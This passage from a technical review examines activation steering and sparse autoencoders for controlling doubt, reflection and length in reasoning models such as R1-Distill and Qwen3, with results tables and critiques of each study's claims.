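Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured what steering away from doubt does to the answers of Qwen3-1.7B. One of the vectors was a difference of means in the style of Venhoff and colleagues, computed from activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs that begin with "Wait". For another, Vitenko trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to turn descriptions back into activations. Vitenko then rewrote descriptions that predicted doubt so that they predicted the next step of the solution, and used the resulting change in the activations as a steering vector. The results on MATH-500 were:

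| Intervention | Doubt paragraphs removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 77% | −1.45 |
| Edited-description vector | 89% | −3.05 |
| Prompt asking for a concise solution | 29% | −1.75 |
| Three random vectors | −5% to 33% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

Comparison with random vectors of the same strength as the edited-description vector shows that the losses aren't due simply to disturbing the model. The losses were larger on harder problems. The edited-description vector caused no loss on the easiest of the five MATH levels and a loss of 8.2 points on the hardest. On 128 competition problems, the loss was 7.0 points with this vector and 5.7 with the difference-of-means vector.

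Few of the model's episodes of doubt are useful. In 1,000 traces, Vitenko made the model answer before and after each episode, which could be up to four paragraphs long. Only 1.8% of the episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. In 41% the answer was right both times, and in most of the others it was wrong both times. A vector built only from the redundant episodes had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with vectors built from the productive episodes or from all of them. Subtracting a single "doubt" vector therefore suppresses productive checks along with redundant ones.

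Adding doubt didn't help either. Reversing the edited-description vector at a quarter of its strength raised doubt paragraphs per trace from 28.7 to 53.2, while accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% interval −3.5 to 2.3). At full strength, 55% of the traces hit the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports somewhat better results for steering. Vectors that promoted reflection raised accuracy, but they consistently did worse than instructing the model to reflect, and suppressing reflection was easier than inducing it.

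Counting doubt words can miss cases where a model checks its work without using them. At full strength on the competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its traces, and a count of English words would miss any doubts it expressed in Chinese.

### Points where the behaviour recurs

All of these vectors depend on examples of the behaviour, and a single trace is an unreliable source of examples. In the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8, the model had a 30% chance of writing "Wait" after line 3. The activation at the end of line 3 is the same whichever word comes next, but it becomes an example of the state before backtracking if the model writes "Wait" and an example of ordinary reasoning if it writes "So".

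Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often a behaviour detected by keywords recurs when the model continues again from the same text. They used the keywords from SEAL, an earlier steering method that finds paragraphs with words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively" and subtracts the mean activation of the other paragraphs from theirs. The keywords picked out 541 points in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on 100 problems. From the text before each point, the researchers sampled ten continuations of up to 128 tokens. The behaviour never recurred at 292 of the points, and only 36 (6.7%) met the researchers' threshold of eight recurrences in ten. The average recurrence rate was 16.7%.

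Their explanation is that each point contributes the behaviour's true direction δ only in proportion to its recurrence rate p, plus noise:

expected difference of means ≈ (average p) · δ

Keeping only the 36 reliable points raises the average p from 0.167 to about 0.9, which makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. But a mean of 36 points is also noisier than a mean of 541, by a factor of about √(541/36) = 3.9 if the noise is independent, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of roughly 1.4. The same trade-off may explain why a stricter threshold of 0.9 gave worse results than 0.8.

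In the full method, Zhuang and colleagues also remove four directions that mostly encode what the question is about. They subtract the resulting vector to suppress reflection. Accuracy on MATH-500 was as follows:

| Vector | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| SEAL with reliable points only | 49.6% | not given |
| Full method | 50.4% | 78.4% |

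The filter accounts for most of the improvement over SEAL. Using fewer points doesn't explain the gain, since vectors from equally small random samples averaged 42.5%. The full method's vector also beat SEAL by 5 and 6 percentage points on two other models with the same architecture.

Much of the benefit of steering in the table probably comes from finishing within the token limit, so the table doesn't establish that less reflection makes the model reason better. A trace that reaches the limit before stating its answer counts as wrong, and accuracy without steering more than tripled when the limit rose. In Vitenko's tests on MATH-500, unsteered answers averaged 5,602 tokens, more than the higher limit here, and suppressing doubt reduced accuracy. SEAL itself lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on 400 other MATH questions.

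The 93.3% figure may also not hold for other models or other ways of finding the points. Vitenko resampled Qwen3-1.7B from 200 paragraph breaks that came right before "Wait", and the next paragraph expressed doubt 96.5% of the time. The two studies used different models and different rules for recognising the behaviour, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. Resampling the points before building a vector would show whether the figure holds in a particular case.

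### Vectors that depend on the state of the reasoning

Even a vector taken from well-chosen points may be wrong for much of the trace. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues against adding the same vector at every token, on the grounds that different phases of reasoning need different directions. For example, doubt may be useful while the model looks for an approach but unnecessary after it has checked the answer twice.

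The simplest way to limit the accuracy lost to steering is to start steering later. When Cheng and colleagues added a weak confidence vector from the first token, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they started after 5,000 tokens, it fell to 79.2%. Averaged over five datasets, the delay reduced the loss from 2.3 points to 0.7, but it made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's result on AIME worse.

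Vitenko tried to use the activations to decide when to steer. A probe at each paragraph break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether a productive check was about to begin. If so, the software left the next few breaks unsteered. Compared with skipping the same share of breaks at random, this saved fewer tokens, and accuracy was 1.0 point lower, which is within the margin of error. The method may have failed to beat random skipping partly because steering changes the later activations that the probe reads.

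Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, vary the vector as well as the timing. Their target is also different, because they steer towards any step that makes progress, whether or not it involves doubt. They prepare a bank of vectors from 200 mathematics problems:

1. They find the paragraph breaks where the next token is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy H = −Σ P(v) log P(v) over possible tokens v. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 give an entropy of 0.61, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20. They keep the top fifth.
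2. At each of these breaks, the model writes 32 possible next paragraphs, and a language model judges which ones make progress.
3. They subtract the mean activation of the unsuccessful paragraphs from the activation of each successful one. Both kinds continue the same text, so the difference is less likely to reflect the topic of the question.
4. They group the breaks by the activation at the last token, and cluster the vectors within each group.

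During generation, the software steers only at uncertain breaks. It finds the group whose average activation is closest to the current activation, picks one of that group's vectors at random, and adds it until the paragraph ends. The strength depends on the entropy. For example, the strength is 0.9 if the current entropy is higher than 90% of the values in the preparation data.

On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 70.0%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, or four more problems out of 30. On Qwen3-14B, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 70.6% to 74.6%, and the average share solved within four attempts rose from 78.6% to 84.4%. Zhang, Shang and colleagues compared their method with unsteered reasoning and with four other methods, which changed prompts, sampling or model weights. None of these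 methods added a fixed steering vector, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from varying the vector. Ablations that removed four components in turn are more informative. Matching the vector to the current activation mattered most, and without it the share of problems solved within four attempts fell by up to 5% in relative terms.

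## Can the length of reasoning be steered?

Subtracting a doubt vector often shortens a trace as a side effect, but several groups have steered length directly, because reasoning-trained models often keep going after they have settled on an answer. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2025) gives an example in which QwQ-32B was asked for the greater of two consecutive positive even integers whose product is 288. The model solved a quadratic equation, found 18 and confirmed that 16 × 18 = 288. It then factored the same equation, got 18 again and started over with new variables. The full trace was 1,761 tokens long.

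Extra tokens use compute and memory, and long traces are wrong more often. In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on MATH-500 problems of the same difficulty and found that traces with wrong answers had many more steps. This doesn't show that the extra steps caused the errors, since a model also generates more steps when it can't find a solution.

Models also sometimes stop too soon. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 85.5% of the hardest MATH problems correctly overall, but only 78.6% in the shortest 5% of its traces. The problem seems limited to very short traces on hard questions, because accuracy was 93.4% in the shortest 20% of traces, and on GSM8K even the shortest 5% were more accurate than average.

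Steering changes what the model writes, so the model can still finish its reasoning in a shorter trace. A probe can also shorten a trace by stopping it early, but this leaves the text before that point unchanged.

### A direction from short to long traces

Sun and colleagues ran their models on 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the traces with more than 1,000 tokens and those with fewer than 100. The steering vector v_ℓ at each layer ℓ is again a difference of means, long traces minus short ones, this time averaged over all the reasoning tokens. They computed one vector after the attention heads and another after the feed-forward block. To steer, they added α · v_ℓ at every layer, with α between −0.08 and 0.08. If a trace reached the token limit (8,192 for GSM8K and 16,384 for MATH), they prompted the model to answer immediately, so the trace did not automatically count as wrong.

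On 200 GSM8K test problems, a higher α made traces longer in all three models, and a negative α lowered accuracy in all three. Longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10% and also helped the 14B model, but it lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by about 10%. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, shortening the traces again lowered accuracy, while lengthening them had no consistent effect.

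Steering one layer at a time had the largest effect in the middle layers. By contrast, *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few activations in the last layers largely govern output length and self-reflection. That study aimed to elicit long reasoning without costly training, so the two studies may have measured different things.

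The vector changes the kind of reasoning as well as its length. One GSM8K problem is to find the percentage of a dance class that takes hip-hop. With α at −0.04, the 8B model only listed the steps ("calculate", "subtract", "convert") in its trace and left the arithmetic for the final answer. With α at 0.04, it calculated 60%, got 55% by a second route, then identified the conflict and found the mistake. All three versions, including the unsteered one, ended at 60%, but a model that postpones its arithmetic has less chance to catch an error.

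### Removing the direction from the weights

Sun and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that push towards short reasoning. Each head multiplies its result by an output matrix W before adding it to the residual stream. They averaged each head's addition over the short traces and measured how far it pointed against v̂, the length direction rescaled to length 1. In the 2% of heads that scored highest, they removed the direction from the output matrix:

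W ← W (I − v̂ v̂ᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and each row of W is a vector in the residual stream. The formula subtracts each row's component along v̂. For example, if v̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a row is (5, 0), the component has size 3. Subtracting 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to v̂. After the edit, these heads can't add anything along v̂, so they can't push towards longer reasoning either.

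The edit changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, before and after the edit, on four of the five benchmarks:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary mathematics | MATH, hardest level | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 68.5% → 86.2% | 75.5% → 74.9% | 82.2% → 82.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.3% → 89.0% | 96.0% → 96.1% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 87.3% → 87.6% |
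| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8% → 93.5% | 95.1% → 96.5% | 90.3% → 91.2% | 91.5% → 91.8% |

The gains on GSM8K are clear, but those on MATH-500 are within the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 2.43 points across all models and benchmarks. The average would be 1.3 points without the 1.5B model's result on MMLU, where the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format.

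The edit mainly lengthened very short traces. On MATH-500, the 8B model's average trace length rose by only 3.6%, but the average for its shortest 5% of traces rose from 160 tokens to 305. Accuracy on the shortest 5% rose from 82.0% to 92.8%, but these traces may cover different problems before and after the edit, so the 10.8-point difference doesn't measure improvement on a fixed set.

### Predicting length before reasoning starts

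Sun and colleagues took their direction from finished traces. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, asked whether the activations already contain information about length before the model writes any reasoning. They fitted a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activation h at the marker that opens the reasoning. They trained the probe on nine tenths of the MATH problems and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Later layers gave better predictions than early ones.

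Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how long to reason. But harder problems get longer traces, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length fairly well.

Sheng and colleagues' steering vector has the same ambiguity, because they built it from difficulty labels. MATH sorts problems into five difficulty levels, and they subtracted the mean activation for level 1 from the mean for each of the other four. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 at the most consistent layer, and were longer for harder levels. They averaged the differences into one vector r and replaced each activation h with h + λr at every layer and position, with λ from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05.

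Lower values of λ gave fewer reasoning tokens and generally lower accuracy. The final answer after the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the vector does not shorten everything the model writes. A moderate positive λ raised accuracy by up to 0.6 points on MATH-500 and by 1.3 to 5.8 points on AIME 2024, while stronger steering gave no further gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. These results show that the direction affects reasoning length, but they don't establish whether the model represents a planned length or only the question's difficulty, and reasons longer when the question is harder.

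The vector acts partly on the marker that closes the reasoning. Negative steering raised that marker's logit (its score before the softmax), and positive steering lowered it. These changes were much larger than those for random tokens or for the token that ends the whole output. Positive steering also raised the scores of words such as "Wait", which Sheng and colleagues take as a sign that the control is not superficial. But the reported changes for "Wait" were all smaller than 0.0000001, so they are weak evidence.

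The researchers multiplied the closing marker's logit by a constant to test whether the marker alone could explain the effect. Doubling the logit cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The other four models changed little. Multiplying by 0.8 made the reasoning run on in all five models, with accuracy near zero.

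Sheng and colleagues infer that the marker's score is a result of planning and not its cause, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, yet the effect of multiplying one logit depends on it. A smaller, additive change to the marker's score might imitate steering better.

### Compressing traces with a vector

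Two methods use steering to save tokens. One is SEAL, the keyword-based method from the previous section. It suppresses two kinds of paragraphs, which Chen and colleagues call reflection (such as "Wait") and transition (such as "Alternatively"). They call all other paragraphs execution. They steer only at the breaks between paragraphs, where the model starts its next step.

Activation-Steered Compression (ASC), a method by Azizi and colleagues, compares the model's own trace for each of 50 problems with a concise, mostly symbolic solution by GPT-4o. The vector v is the average difference between the activations at the last token of each solution, and ASC adds γ · v at every generated token.

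To choose γ, Azizi and colleagues limit how much steering may change the next-token probabilities. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and set a limit of 0.001. With v rescaled to length 1, they prove that

KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

where a is the rate at which the logits change along v, and L limits how fast that rate itself changes. If L is negligible and a is 0.5, the largest safe γ is 2√0.001 / 0.5, or about 0.13.

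This guarantee covers one forward pass. A divergence of 0.001 per token can add up to 2 over 2,000 tokens, and the bound also leaves out the effect of earlier steered tokens on later ones through the key-value cache. In practice, a is a median over 50 activations, so about half of them have a higher value. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to pick a starting strength, but it can't guarantee that a whole trace stays close to the original.

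The following results all use random sampling:

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Tokens | Saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 4,021 → 2,976 | 26% | +1.7 |
| SEAL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,334 → 2,695 | 19% | +1.6 |
| SEAL | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 3,650 → 3,160 | 13% | +1.4 |
| SEAL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 7,639 → 6,468 | 15% | +2.6 |
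| SEAL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | 6,609 → 5,871 | 11% | +6.6 |
| SEAL | QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 5,610 → 4,959 | 12% | +6.6 |
| ASC | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 61% | +0.2 |
| ASC | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 34% | 0.0 |
| ASC | QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 51% | +0.4 |
| ASC | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,080 → 536 | 50% | 0.0 |
| ASC | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 2,610 → 850 | 67% | +0.2 |
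| ASC | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 1,530 → 830 | 46% | −0.1 |

ASC saved more tokens than SEAL, but the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. The studies used different sampling settings, and before steering, the same 7B model used 650 more tokens on MATH-500 in the ASC study than in the SEAL study. Azizi and colleagues include SEAL in their comparison, but their SEAL figures match those that Chen and colleagues obtained without random sampling.

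SEAL's best-known result is an 11-point gain on MATH-500 for the 1.5B model, from 67.0% to 78.0%. In that test, the model always chose the most likely token, which can trap a reasoning model in endless repetition. With sampling, the unsteered model already scored 79.9%, and SEAL added only 1.7 points. Most of the 11-point gain therefore probably came from breaking loops.

A simpler method also comes close to SEAL. Chen and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" without changing any activations. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B then scored 92.1% with 3,150 tokens, compared with 92.5% and 3,160 tokens for SEAL. SEAL did better on the two smaller models, perhaps partly because a model can express the same doubt in other words. Chen and colleagues found more of this rewording after they lowered the scores.

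Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) report in the ACL version of the ASC paper that an 8B model ran 2.7 times as fast on MATH-500. The token counts in the 2025 preprint would explain a speed-up of only about 1.5 times for its 8B model, so the rest needs another explanation.

### When shorter means worse

Sun and colleagues (ThinkEdit) found that shortening R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces lowered its accuracy on GSM8K. Azizi and colleagues (ASC) removed two thirds of the same model's tokens on the same benchmark without lowering accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the two steering vectors shorten traces in different ways. ThinkEdit's short examples have fewer than 100 tokens and can be just outlines, while ASC's are complete solutions with less prose. The prompts and steering strengths also differed.

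Accuracy depends on which steps steering removes. When Chen and colleagues steered the 7B model away from execution steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. Weakening reflection alone raised it to 88.6%, though removing as much reflection and transition as possible did not always give the best result. Beyond a certain steering strength γ, ASC continued to shorten traces, but accuracy dropped sharply.

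More of the reasoning can be cut on easy questions than on hard ones. Sheng and colleagues shortened reasoning on the easiest MATH problems and on MMLU without losing accuracy, whereas Vitenko's doubt vector did the most harm on the hardest problems.

The number of tokens alone can't show whether a cut was harmless. Sheng and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, include two traces lengths that look the wrong way round:

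| λ | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 886 | 3,910 | 6,035 | 6,366 | 6,168 | 5,137 |
| Accuracy | 15.4% | 23.2% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% | 50.2% |

At λ = 0.2 the model used about 900 fewer tokens than at λ = −0.05 and scored 6 points higher. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the lowest scores probably reflect many outputs without a usable answer.

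Removing similar numbers of tokens from a reasoning trace can affect the answer differently. Suppose the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8 had a sixth line that checked the 110 again. Removing that line would save about as many tokens as removing the correction in line 4, but without the correction the model would answer 100.

Average accuracy can hide such losses as well. Suppose that, in a set of 500 problems, steering corrects 20 answers by stopping endless loops but makes 15 others wrong by removing checks that would have caught a mistake. The traces would be shorter and accuracy would still rise by one percentage point. Researchers could detect the losses by counting how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They would need to run each problem several times with and without steering, because random sampling also changes some answers.

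## Do sparse autoencoders find features for reasoning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn features for parts of the reasoning that nobody thought to look for, whereas a steering vector starts from a behaviour that a researcher has already named. The interpretability company Goodfire trained the first SAEs on DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents two of them, one trained on R1's activations on a custom reasoning dataset and the other on its activations on OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning. The announcement doesn't say which layer the activations came from.

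SAE features have no names at first, so researchers label each one by reading the passages where it is most active and guessing what they have in common. Goodfire published these passages for every feature. It reports that many features match behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking. Its two steering examples use other features, one labelled "Answer Quickly" and one labelled "Division", which is used to swap the operator in "What is 1024 times 2?"

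Goodfire found that steering R1 worked only after the model had begun its reasoning with an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt. For some features, R1 returned to its original behaviour at high steering strengths, and its output became incoherent only at still higher ones. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, but both mean that a test at one position and one strength can miss a feature that can steer the model.

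### Ranking features by reasoning words

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers need a way to pick candidates. To narrow the search, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared R1's traces with ordinary written solutions to the same problems. They chose ten words that were much more frequent in the traces and that suggest uncertainty, reflection or exploration. Their SAE has 65,536 features and takes activations from layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. About 85 features are active per token, and together they explain 84% of the variance in the activations.

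Their ReasonScore compares a feature's activity near the ten words with its activity elsewhere:

score = (share near the words) · H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's mean activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H is an entropy between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature has a share of 0.4% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten, H is 1 and the score is 0.3%. If it responds to only two, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.07%. A detector for "wait" alone has an H of 0 and a negative score, so the formula excludes single-word detectors. But a feature that detects hesitant wording in general would score very high.

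Galichin and colleagues read through the 200 highest-scoring features and judged 46 to be interpretable as uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with each one by adding twice its maximum activation along its direction. On MATH-500, 9 of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little or no cost, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. They took the nine best, plus one that shortened traces, to further benchmarks. Some of the results, each a majority vote over four answers, were:

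| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA Diamond | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 | 50.0% | 7,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 53.0% | 7,500 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 51.0% | 9,000 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 | 46.5% | 6,700 |

The largest gain, on AIME, is four more problems out of 30. The researchers chose nine of the features because they did well on MATH-500, which partly explains the gains on that benchmark. The researchers associate better accuracy with longer reasoning, but feature 61104 improved all three scores while making traces slightly shorter.

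To test whether the features existed before reasoning training, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model with general text, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both in turn. They found only 4% of the 46 features with the base model and reasoning text, compared with 51% to 60% with the reasoning model and reasoning text. They conclude that most of the features emerge with reasoning training. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports directions that only distilled models contain. But Galichin and colleagues found none of the 46 features with the reasoning model and general text, even though that model should have them, so an SAE's dictionary can evidently lack a feature that the model has.

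### One activation per step

A dictionary trained on every token spends much of its capacity on details of the current word. The unsupervised dictionary in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, a method called RISE, uses one activation per reasoning step, read at the line break that ends it. Its training penalises the number of active features, ‖z‖₀, instead of their total activity:

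‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The sparse autoencoder has only 2,048 features and was trained on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's responses to 500 MATH problems. After it was trained, GPT-5 labelled each step in the responses as reflection, backtracking or other. The features most active on reflection and backtracking formed fairly tight clusters, while those for other steps were scattered.

The researchers averaged the features specific to reflection into one vector w of length 1, then changed how much of it each step's activation contained:

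h′ = h + α · w(w · h)

Setting α to −1 removes the component along w, and setting it to 1 doubles it. The number of reflection steps on AIME 2025 rose with α, from 58.6 at −1.5 to 73.6 at −1, 90.5 at 0, 131.0 at 1 and 166.9 at 1.5. The same features also worked on science questions and logic puzzles, which the SAE had not seen in training.

These effects are large, but the vectors come from the last layer. Only the output layer follows it, so the change can't reach later tokens through the key-value cache. It can only alter which word opens the next step. A vector that merely made "Wait" more or less likely could produce the same counts. RISE's confidence vector, which suppresses both reflection and backtracking, is consistent with this explanation because it shifted the most common opening words from "Wait" and "Alternatively" towards numbers and other words of calculation.

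### Compressing a whole step

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, compress the step itself. An encoder reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and produces a sparse vector z. A decoder receives z and everything before the current step, and has to write that step again. With C for the earlier text and t₁ to t_L for the step's tokens, the training objective is

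−(1/L) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | C, z, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the decoder predicts the step's words, and the second is the usual sparsity penalty. During training, the software raises λ when z is too active and lowers it when z is too inactive. Because the decoder also receives the context, z needs to hold only the information that is new in the step. In line 5 of the toy trace, "102 plus 8 is 110", the numbers 102 and 8 are already in the text, so z would mainly need to record the decision to add them.

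Yang and colleagues then trained small neural networks to use a step's features to predict whether the step was correct and whether it followed logically from the earlier steps. The simplest baseline always picks the more common label.

| Input to the classifier | Correct step, GSM8K | Correct step, MATH-500 | Logical step, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (commoner label) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
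| Token SAE, last token of the step | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% |
| Token SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step SAE, Qwen version | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step SAE, Llama version | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

The step features beat the baseline by 8 to 16 percentage points on correctness and by 17 to 22 on logicality. They also clearly beat token features on logicality, but token features were slightly better at predicting correctness on MATH-500. GPT-4o-mini supplied the MATH-500 labels, so the scores on that dataset measure agreement with another model's judgement.

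Yang and colleagues infer that language models partly know whether a step is correct as they generate it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the encoder reads the finished step before it produces z. The encoder and decoder are small language models (Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B) trained for this task on existing solutions. Their features describe the text of steps, so they are useful for sorting or checking steps but needn't match anything inside the model that wrote them.

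### Adding time to the loss

Another option is to keep one activation per token but train the SAE to use some features for content that lasts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for such high-level content. These features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the remaining 80% fill in what they miss. An extra contrastive term makes the high-level features similar at neighbouring tokens. Let aᵢ be their values at a token of text i and bᵢ their values at the token before it. With s for cosine similarity and N texts in a batch, the term is

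−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(aᵢ, bⱼ) ]

plus the same expression with a and b exchanged. Take a batch of two texts. If neighbouring tokens have a similarity of 0.9 and tokens from different texts 0.1, the expression equals 0.37. A lazy solution that gave every token the same features would make all similarities 1 and raise it to 0.69. The term therefore rewards features that stay constant within a text and differ between texts.

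On Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, the high-level features identified a text's topic much better than standard SAE features did, with little loss of grammatical information. Neither model is reasoning-trained, but *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied the method to reinforcement learning for reasoning. The contrastive term suits topics better than turning points because it discourages high-level features from changing abruptly. In the toy trace, for example, the model goes back on its result within a single token, "Wait". *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) objects that conceptual features often appear at scattered positions, and instead trains SAEs on the average activation of a whole span.

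### Why sparsity may favour simple cues

All of these methods leave open whether a feature responds to reasoning or to the way reasoning models write. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical argument for expecting the latter. They model an activation during reasoning as

h = a · v₁ + b · g

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue such as the word "wait", and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. That variation stands for the many ways to carry out and phrase the same reasoning. With a penalty of λ‖z‖₁ and a perfect dictionary, the best sparse code moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets smaller ones to exactly zero.

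Let a and b both be 1, so that the cue and the rest are equally large overall, and let λ be 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, however many directions the rest is spread over. If the rest is spread over 4 directions, its coordinates are typically around 0.5, and about half of its squared size remains. If it is spread over 400, they are typically around 0.05, far below the cut-off of 0.2, and almost nothing remains.

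The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning varies in many directions while its cues vary in few. If a language model represented "this result needs checking" along one stable direction, the same penalty would preserve that direction. Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as a simplification that motivates their experiments.

### Injected words and counterexamples

For those experiments, they took 1,000 texts from each of two sets of reasoning traces and 1,000 from general web text, all cut to 64 tokens. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose maximum activation differed most between reasoning and web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly into web text. They measured the effect by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation.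 They tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted only the strongest effect.

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. This range includes effects that Ma and colleagues classify as weak. One of the dictionaries was the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its 100 candidates divided as follows:

| Effect of inserted tokens | Mathematics traces | General question traces |
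|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 46 | 25 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 14 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | 23 | 41 |

Even a large d doesn't show that the inserted words activate a feature as strongly as a real trace does, because d compares the altered web text only with the original web text.

Features with a negligible effect went on to a second test, in which Gemini 3 Pro tried to find counterexamples. To see how the two tests work, suppose a feature's activation peaks at 10, on line 4 of the toy trace: "Wait, 10 times 6 is 60 and 7 times 6 is 42, so 17 times 6 is 102."

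1. The researchers insert "Wait" and two other favourite tokens into a web page about train times. If the activation clearly rises, the feature counts as driven by tokens and the testing ends. Suppose it hardly moves.
2. Gemini reads the passages that activate the feature and proposes that it detects someone going back on a statement.
3. Gemini writes text without reasoning that fits this description, such as "Wait, the shop is closed on Mondays, so let's go on Tuesday." The activation is 6. Anything above half the peak, here 5, is a false positive.
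4. Gemini rewrites line 4 with the same content: "The 92 was a mistake, since 60 plus 42 is 102." The activation is 0.3. Anything below a twentieth of the peak, here 0.5, is a false negative.

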